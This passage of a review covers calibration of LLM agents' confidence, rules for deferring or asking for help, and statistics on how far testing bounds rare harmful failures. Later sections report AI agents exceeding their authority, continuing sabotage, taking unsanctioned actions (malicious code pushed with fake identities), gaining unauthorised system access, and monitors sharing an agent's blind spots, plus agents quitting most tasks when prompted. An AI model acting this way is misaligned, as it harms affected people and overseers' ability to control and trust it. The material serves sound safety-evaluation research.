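Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on how a step's success is defined. Their example counts a step as successful if it achieves its own immediate goal. Another definition would count a step as successful only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. Under that definition, the first step always fails when the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, so the agent's 50% confidence is no longer calibrated and the example no longer supports their result.

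The second definition does not fully remove the problem, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it does. If both steps succeed when the same coin flip lands heads, each still counts as a success half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2. The definition is also hard to apply because the agent must determine whether the task can still succeed, which is the problem it started with.

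The product rule, which multiplies the success probabilities of the steps, also assumes that one failed step ruins the task. This isn't true of agents that retry a failed search or change their plan. Ten independent steps with a 90% success rate give a 35% chance of completing the task. If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, this rises to 90%. Lin and colleagues state that the product rule doesn't apply to such agents.

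Their proposed measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, avoids both difficulties. At each step, the agent estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed, and the analyst compares these estimates with the final outcome. The calculation is otherwise the same as for ordinary expected calibration error, and nobody has to judge whether any single step was correct.

### Stated confidence at each step of real runs

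Lin and colleagues used this measure on an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, and could take up to six steps.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average stated chance of success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
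| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

A run that needs a fourth step is likely to fail. The agent's confidence falls at that point, but not nearly enough. Pooling all the steps gives a calibration error of 0.125, which hides the change from underconfidence to overconfidence. A standard correction fitted to the pooled data reduced this error to 0.028 but widened the gap between confidence and the success rate at step six from 32 percentage points to 41.

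The team also built a baseline that used only the step number. Its pooled calibration error was 0.046, much lower than that of the agent's uncorrected estimates. The agent was slightly better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, scoring 0.591 against the baseline's 0.562, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The team repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, and with two smaller open models on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The table gives stated confidence minus actual success, in percentage points. On HotpotQA, "early" means the first two steps and "late" means the fourth step onward. On ALFWorld, they mean the first ten and last ten steps.

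| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap | Better at ranking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 | Step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 | Step number |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, when an operator would most need a warning, though the result for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%) but had about twice the pooled calibration error.

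The step number predicts success well on ALFWorld because successful runs tend to end early, while failing runs continue towards the limit. An operator always knows the step number, so stated confidence is worth collecting only if it adds information. For Qwen3.5-9B, the ranking scores were 0.533 for stated confidence and 0.755 for the step number. For Llama, stated confidence scored 0.293, well below chance, meaning that higher confidence tended to accompany failure. Recalibrating Llama's estimates reduced their calibration error to less than 0.001 but raised the ranking score only to 0.498. The correction made the estimates nearly identical, so they matched the average success rate but did not distinguish successful runs from failing ones.

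When asked about the current step instead of the whole task, both models were underconfident throughout their ALFWorld runs, even when they were overconfident about the task late in those runs. Confidence about steps therefore cannot be used in place of confidence about the task, or vice versa.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model among the four, and it was tested only on the short task, where its runs averaged 2.7 steps. The evidence about long runs comes from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. It shows that good confidence estimates for individual steps don't guarantee good estimates for the whole task, but the gap could be much larger or smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

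### Where the steps depended on one another

ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number. They ran each game several times to separate dependence between steps from differences in difficulty between games.

For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' success rates gave a 49% chance of making no mistake in the first 20 steps, but the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. Such underestimates would be expected if steps were positively dependent, meaning that success on one step makes success on others more likely. The measured strength of this dependence varied greatly with the definition of a correct step. The correlation was only 0.035 under the lenient definition above, but 0.395 when a step had to make progress. For Llama, dependence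 was clear under the stricter definitions but not under the lenient one.

The team also gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions. The questions were either mathematics or trivia, and the model answered them either in one conversation or separately, with 150 chains for each of these four conditions. Only mathematics questions in a shared conversation showed positive dependence, with a correlation of 0.089 and a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.159. This is weak evidence because the team ran four such tests without correcting for their number. The near-zero results are also unsurprising, since no question used the answer to another.

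In the condition with positive dependence, the model answered all four questions correctly in 42% of chains. Multiplying the true success rates gives 37%, while multiplying the model's stated confidences gives 84% on average. Overconfidence therefore added 47 percentage points to the estimate, while ignoring dependence removed only 5. Better estimates for each step would have helped far more here than a better rule for combining them.

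On ALFWorld, the first mistake came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. At that step, both models stated about 85% confidence in their action. In about 60% of runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to where it had been, as measured by the steps remaining. But only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama, counting those where the agent never got back. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the mistake. Harder games could also cause both more mistakes and more failures, so the mistakes may not fully explain the low success rates.

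### Learning from the whole run

A run contains evidence about its likely success beyond the percentages the agent states. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, that calculates 48 statistics from a run, most of them based on token probabilities. They include how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these statistics into an estimated probability of success.

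The model is simple because labelled runs are hard to obtain. With 100 to 400 runs for training, it was more accurate and stable than larger neural networks. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with a version of the model that selects the most useful statistics. SimpleQA contains factual questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, new method | Ranking score, stated | Ranking score, new method |
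|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error almost disappeared, but the ranking hardly improved. Much of the gain could come from lowering every estimate on a test that the agent usually fails. The method had also learned from labelled runs of the same test, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. On GPQA, ordinary temperature scaling of the average token probability already reduced calibration error to 0.136. The improvements in ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the run contains useful signs of failure.

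The signs that predicted success differed between tasks. Confidence at the first and last steps mattered most on GPQA, while predicting success on SimpleQA required a wider mix of signs. A model trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, which also involves looking up facts, but its calibration error on GPQA was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a model trained on GPQA. A model trained on one set of multiple-choice questions had a calibration error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam.

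Zhang and colleagues then trained a general version on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. Its calibration error was 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA directly, but its ranking score was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686. An operator could use this version before collecting any labelled runs of a new task. It still needs token probabilities, and it may not be as well calibrated on other tasks, since transfer between other tests was poor.

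Training a method to spot the step where a run went wrong would require labels for individual steps, but Oh and colleagues found that only four of the 44 agent benchmarks they surveyed label every turn.

### Combining beliefs by Bayes' rule

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving the language models as they are and adding a separate controller that chooses which model or tool to use next. The controller assigns a probability to something that matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and updates that probability by Bayes' rule after each result. It calls another tool only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

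Suppose the controller starts with a 50% belief that the code works. A reviewing model approves 80% of working code and 40% of faulty code, so its approval doubles the odds and raises the belief to 67%. Approval from a second, independent reviewer with the same approval rates would raise it to 80%. But if the second reviewer is a copy that always agrees with the first, its approval adds no information, so the belief should stay at 67%.

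Papamarkou and colleagues recognise this problem of correlated evidence and the risk that the controller has the wrong approval rates. They suggest checking the controller's beliefs against measured outcomes, giving less weight to evidence that may overlap, and passing the decision to someone else when the belief is fragile. These precautions are sensible but require the same knowledge about dependence that is missing when an agent multiplies its step confidences, and although Bayes' rule includes this dependence explicitly, it does not supply its value.

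The proposal has the advantage of representing uncertainty at the level where decisions are made. A model can give its next word a probability near one while the outcome of the task remains in doubt, so its token probabilities are a poor substitute for a belief about the task. It is not yet known whether an explicit controller would outperform well-designed prompts. Papamarkou and colleagues offer examples and design patterns but no tested system, and they acknowledge limited evidence that prompting falls short because it lacks explicit probabilities. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found no agent system that implements the design.

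### Failing a task and causing harm

All these experiments scored whether the agent completed its task, not whether it caused harm. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person. On ALFWorld, a failure often means only that the agent ran out of steps in a simulated household task. A successful run can also do damage, for example if an agent books the right flight but sends the passenger's passport details to the wrong company.

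Suppose one agent fails 10% of its tasks, always by running out of time, and another fails only 2% but deletes a customer's records in half of those failures. The second agent is more reliable but causes harm once in every 100 tasks, while the first causes none. A perfectly calibrated forecast of task success would favour the second agent. Forecasting the harm would require recording harmful outcomes separately, including those in successful runs. Oh and colleagues call for evaluation beyond task failure, but the additions they list are task difficulty, the number of valid solutions and ambiguity that the agent can't resolve, and do not include harm.

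## When an agent should stop, ask or hand over

The payoffs of +1 and −99 gave an agent a rule for when to refuse. The general form of that rule dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. A right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs λ, a number between 0 and ½. If the likeliest answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should decline whenever

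p < 1 − λ.

With the earlier payoffs, compared with a success, refusing loses 1 and a harm loses 100, so λ is 0.01 and the agent needs to be 99% sure before acting.

A stricter threshold lowers the error rate among the cases a system handles but leaves more cases for someone else. Research on selective prediction studies this trade-off. The table shows it for a calibrated system that is 98% sure of its answer in 600 cases, 85% sure in 300 and 60% sure in 100.

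| Cases the system answers | Share handled | Error rate among them | Average cost if λ = 0.1 | Average cost if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those at 98% | 60% | 2.0% | 0.052 | 0.092 |
| Those at 98% or 85% | 90% | 6.3% | 0.067 | 0.077 |
| All | 100% | 9.7% | 0.097 | 0.097 |

An error rate means little without the share of cases handled, since this system can lower its rate from 9.7% to 2% just by declining 400 cases. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing systems over the whole range of thresholds. They also note that such comparisons leave out the losses from abandoning a task halfway, which agents often incur.

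### A helper who can also be wrong

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, but whoever takes over the case may get it wrong too. Learning to defer takes this into account. The system should hand a case over only when

its own expected loss > the helper's expected loss + the cost of asking.

Suppose a model is 70% sure about a blurred X-ray, and the radiologist gets 35% of such images wrong. The model should keep the case, because its own chance of error is 30%. On a second image, the model is 90% sure, the radiologist would be wrong 2% of the time, and asking carries a penalty of 0.03. The model should defer, because its 0.10 chance of error is greater than 0.05, the sum of the radiologist's error rate and the penalty. A threshold on the model's confidence could not produce both decisions, because the model should defer on the image it is more sure about. Lin and colleagues describe a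 related result about training, that common objectives that rely on the model's confidence can miss the best combination of model and deferral rule even with unlimited data.

A helper often has useful information that the model lacks, such as what a doctor learns by talking to the patient. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that people without such information tend to do worse on average than statistical models. Handing a case to a person who lacks it can therefore increase errors.

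### Why the likelier failure may not be the one to stop

As with the wrongly opened file and the misdirected email, two mistakes can be equally likely but differ in how easily someone can undo them. Lin and colleagues use a measure called intervention advantage, which compares what happens with and without an intervention i, given the history h of the task so far:

A_i(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h].

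U is the value of the outcome, including any loss from the intervention itself. In the example below, U is measured in minutes of the user's time. Asking takes 2 minutes, and the user's answer prevents nine out of ten mistakes that are still preventable.

| Situation | Chance of a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Expected value of continuing | Expected value of asking | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
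| About to open a file | 30% | 1 | −0.3 | −2.03 | −1.73 |
| About to email passport details | 2% | 500 | −10 | −3 | +7 |
| Email already sent | 2% | 500 | −10 | −12 | −2 |

The agent should open the file without asking but check before it sends the email, even though the email is 15 times less likely to go wrong. Any threshold on the probability of failure that is low enough to make the agent ask about the email would also make it ask about the file. A threshold on expected loss would give the right decision in these two cases but not in the third, where the expected loss is still 10 but asking can no longer help.

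The timing of a request for help matters as much as the accuracy of the agent's uncertainty estimate, because waiting may give the agent better evidence about whether it needs help but may also take it past the point where help is useful. A risk threshold is enough to decide when to intervene only if the benefit of intervening rises steadily with risk. This holds under Chow's rule, where the only alternative to answering carries a fixed penalty.

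### Training a monitor on what help achieves

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much is lost by using a risk threshold to decide what an agent should do. They replayed agents' runs on ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, up to a chosen point, then tried every option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert that knew the solution, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so the risk alone isn't enough to choose between them.

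Recalibration does not help, because it changes the scores but keeps their order. It cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret from using that score stayed at 0.318. The team then trained two monitors that differed only in what they learned to predict. Average regret was 0.513 for the one that predicted failure and 0.094 for the one that predicted the payoff from handing over.

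In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took the expert's place. With the rule based on failure risk, the agent handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. With a controller trained on the results of handovers, it handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task led to success on 40%.

The benefit was much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was the same model checking its own answer. The method also needs an environment in which researchers can return to the same moment and try something else, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but not once a real email has been sent.

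Interventions can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, let p be the agent's failure rate when left alone, r the share of failures that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p r − (1 − p) d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). They built a critic that predicted failure very well, with a ranking score of 0.94 out of 1. When it expected failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or showed the agent a warning. On HotpotQA questions, this lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. On ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B nearly always failed, the warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

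Vasudev and colleagues suggest running a pilot of 50 tasks before turning on any intervention. From their ALFWorld pilot, they estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, so intervening should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time. However, 50 tasks at that failure rate include only five or six successes, so the estimate of d is rough.

### Asking a person or a larger model

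*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early example of a robot planner that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The planner keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff on 400 held-out scenarios so that the right option is kept in a chosen share of new ones, such as 85%. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

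For longer tasks, the researchers calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen level. They adjusted that level so that both methods produced the same share of correct plans.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
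|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |

Asking for help made the robots much more successful, and conformal calibration mainly reduced how often they asked. The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution, which is why the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, so the 15% error rate it allows could include putting the metal bowl in the microwave. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were less useful, the planner still reached its target but needed help in 86% of cases.

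*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) hands over to a larger model instead of a person. A small model proposes each action, and the larger one takes over the step if the small model's token probabilities are too low. The researchers chose the threshold using 100 practice runs, aiming for five calls to the larger model per task. The table gives results for 400 ALFWorld tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Total cost |
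|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68% | $9 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 for uncertain steps | 81% | $16 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 for random steps | 77% | $14 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78% | $45 |

Handing about 15% of steps to the larger model let the small model match it at roughly a third of the cost. But choosing those steps at random gave about 70% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the larger model's help rather than the timing of the requests. Requests triggered by uncertainty also came mostly late in a task, because the small model became more uncertain as a failing run went on. Late help can still be useful when the agent is searching for a lost object, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

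*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) sets two thresholds with a statistical guarantee. One stops a small model's reasoning once its choice has settled, and the other passes uncertain actions to a larger model. The method tries many pairs of thresholds on held-out runs. It keeps a pair only if statistical tests show that average success is above a chosen floor and the share of steps passed to the larger model is below a chosen limit.

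Testing many pairs of thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so each pair must meet a stricter standard. With 20 pairs and an overall error probability of 10%, each test may be wrong only 0.5% of the time. In a simulated household task with 150 calibration runs and a minimum success rate of 52%, a pair must succeed in about 63% of the runs to qualify. The selected thresholds met both requirements on average and used 64% less reasoning than a version that set only the deferral threshold.

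This guarantee covers average success on tasks like those in the calibration runs. It doesn't limit harm, and the minimum success rate set for HotpotQA was only 22%. If no pair passes the tests, the system turns deferral off and lets the small model act alone. That keeps the number of calls within budget, but an operator worried about harm would want the opposite fallback.

### Evidence about harmful actions

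The experiments with monitors, robots and larger models all measured completed tasks, regret or cost. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, scored safety separately. They tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions left out something important. Another language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

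Telling agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely raised their average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Telling them only that they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet responded most strongly to the full instruction, quitting 72% of its tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score did not improve.

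This is direct evidence that agents do less harm when they hold back, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty estimates, because a prompt triggered the quitting rather than a measured score. An agent that quit 72% of its tasks at random would also do less harm. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the agents chose better than random, but most of them started with helpfulness scores of around 1 out of 3, so they had little helpfulness to lose.

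Two benchmarks from 2026 also count harmful or unauthorized actions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) cites AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked the user first. This is only a correlation, since more careful agents may be more likely both to ask and to stay within their authority.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each harmful task, a fact about a person should have stopped the agent from confirming an action. When asked to judge whether the action should stop, agents that reasoned first said yes for 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of matched harmless ones. But prompting agents to make this check during the task reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points, or 5.3 points for agents that didn't reason first. The check worked better when the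 important fact was on the current screen than when the agent had read it several screens earlier.

An agent can therefore recognise a danger when someone points it out and still miss it while working. None of these three studies changed the accuracy of an uncertainty estimate and then counted harmful actions, so they don't show how much a better estimate would help.

### What people do with the question

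A person who receives a set of options still has to choose without knowing which option is more likely. Suppose a system tells a doctor that a patient has psoriasis or melanoma, and missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The doctor should refer the patient if the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. But the system could give the same set whether that chance is 3% or 45%. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies for choosing, including treating all the options as equally likely and guarding against the worst one. Either of these would lead the doctor to refer the patient in both cases, even though 3% is below the threshold.

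People also use these sets in different ways. In earlier studies that Hullman and colleagues discuss, some participants made their own judgement first and then checked whether the set included it, while others considered only the options listed. Clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky. This is dangerous if they assume the average guarantee applies to an individual patient, a mistake that also appears in some published papers.

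KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people answered one in ten of the kitchen robot's requests incorrectly, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target.

Too many requests can make those errors more common. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 actions would cause harm, and the more informative of the two forecasters would have the agent ask about 2,000 actions, including 460 of the harmful ones. If a reviewer with 2,000 requests catches 95% of the harmful actions among them, 63 harmful actions go ahead, including the 40 that the agent never asked about. If a reviewer with all 10,000 requests gets tired and catches only 70%, asking about everything is slower and also lets 150 harmful actions go ahead.

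The wording and content of a question matter too. Lin and colleagues describe methods that choose the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants, and ask it only if the answer is worth the interruption. A user can say which of two files to delete but may not know whether a program still needs that file, so the agent should look that up itself. Pochampally found that a plain "yes" settled 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but was far less reliable when the agent had combined a request for permission with a request for information.

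### Agents that never ask

A rule that triggers on uncertainty does nothing when the agent is confidently wrong. More reasoning may make this worse. Farzaneh and Simeone found signs that long reasoning made their small model more confident in poor actions, so it handed over fewer of them. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem in robots that carry on when they are uncertain about what they see or can physically do. Some of these robots may have a useful uncertainty signal that their decision rule doesn't use.

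Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and compared their decisions with those of three human annotators. The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of cases where the annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of cases where the annotators would have acted. In these tests, the models judged a proposed action. When they had to carry out the tasks themselves with tools, all ten stopped to ask less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

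One safeguard is to require permission for certain irreversible actions, however confident the agent is. Lin and colleagues suggest that such coarse limits can reduce the worst harm when detailed confidence estimates are inaccurate. The agent can then use its uncertainty estimate to decide which of the remaining actions need permission, which keeps the number of requests manageable. Models seem able to follow such rules. Three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written policies made the right decision at least 97% of the time, averaged over the types of case. Without such a policy, making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose it by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

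## What test results can say before a system is released

An agent's uncertainty estimate concerns its next action, while a developer deciding whether to release the agent is uncertain about how often it will cause harm over all its uses. If the agent reliably flags the actions it is uncertain about, the developer can lower that rate by narrowing its permissions, so that it acts alone only on clear cases and a person approves the rest. Suppose an agent would cause harm once in 1,000 uses and flags 95% of the harmful actions beforehand. If reviewers stop every harmful action it flags, the rate falls to once in 20,000 uses.

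Testers would have to check the 95% detection rate separately. To show with 95% confidence that the agent flags at least 95% of harmful actions, they would need 59 harmful cases, and the agent would have to flag every one. An agent that flags exactly 95% of harmful actions would do that only about 5% of the time. If one use in 1,000 is harmful, testers would have to watch about 59,000 uses to collect 59 cases. They could write the harmful cases themselves, but the agent may recognise an invented danger more easily than a real one.

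### What a clean record rules out

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n. For 3,000 tests the limit is about 0.1%, so a system that passed them all could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. One failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

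The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but 3,000 tests can't show that. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but would still fail about ten times in a million uses. Testers need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade ago. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as American drivers, whose death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate was no higher would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring such a rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400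 years for the same fleet, and a lower death rate would take even more miles to measure. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives a mile. The useful calculation would then be how much confidence the driving adds. Suppose engineers start with an 80% belief that their system fails once in a million uses and a 20% belief that it fails once in 1,000. They expect about 200 failures in a million uses. After 3,000 clean tests, their belief in the worse rate falls to 1.2%, and they expect about 13 failures. That figure is much more reassuring than a limit of 1,000 failures, but most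 of the reassurance comes from what the engineers believed at the start.

### Similar tests and identical copies

Test sets often contain many versions of the same situation, such as ten wordings of one request. If the results within a group of g tests have a correlation of ρ, then n tests are worth about

n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 tests in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 3,000/5.5, or about 545. The limit after a clean record rises to about 0.55%, which allows 5,500 failures in a million uses.

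The formula comes from the precision of an average. It gives a cautious count for a clean record, since some patterns of dependence with the same correlation would make the 3,000 tests count as 1,650. But testers can't calculate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare. They have to take it from earlier models or assume the worst case, in which ten similar tests count as one and the limit is 1%.

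Dependence also widens the error bars on failures that testers do observe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, placed models in the role of research agents at an AI company and checked whether they would continue attempts at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. How much these differences mean depends on the number of runs. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, the 95% margin on the difference is

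1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n).

With 100 runs per model, the gap between 7% and 3% would be 4 points with a margin of error of 6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 runs per model, the margin would be 1.9 points, but it would grow to 4.5 if the runs came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Opus 4.7's clean record over 100 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. Comparing both models case by case on the same scenarios usually narrows the margin, because a hard scenario affects both.

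Unlike ten employees, who bring different knowledge and habits to a task, ten copies of a model have identical parameters, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead others. Random sampling makes their answers vary without removing the shared weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. IT Brief UK reports that AISI traced the incident to a single hacking challenge. In one run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the maintainer refused. At a rate of 9 in 43, a single run of that challenge would have had a 79% chance of showing no unsanctioned action. A company that gave the same task to 1,000 copies could expect about 200 such failures at once.

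A monitor can share the weakness too. AISI notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 uses, and its monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the misses are independent of what caused the harm, one harmful action in 100,000 uses goes undetected. If the monitor is a copy that makes the same misjudgement as the agent, nearly all the harmful actions go undetected.

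These calculations also assume that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.2% after 3,000 tests with no observed failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a failure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low failure rate. All four incidents also came from tests built by one outside partner, in which the model had been told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration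 connected it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how often a model would fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request might refuse it every time or only 99% of the time, and one response rarely shows which. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the small probabilities of such failures to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. (Wu and Hilton had earlier forecast a narrower case, the chance that a model outputs one particular token.) The method has four steps.

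1. Collect test queries like those expected in use. For each one, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a specific harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.
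4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert that score back into a probability.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by a constant factor below 1. In this example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries and the factor is 0.75.

| Queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability | Basis |
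|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The developer may care more about whether any response shows the behaviour than about the riskiest query. The probability that at least one response shows it is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability for query i and the product runs over all queries. This can be high even if each query's risk is low, as in the earlier case of 100 uses with a 1% risk each.

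Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some missed by far more. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

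Jones and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary use. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In cases where no test prompt had produced a misaligned choice, the method's forecasts of how often one would occur were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000. They acknowledge that choosing a bad option on a questionnaire is different from carrying it out in the world.

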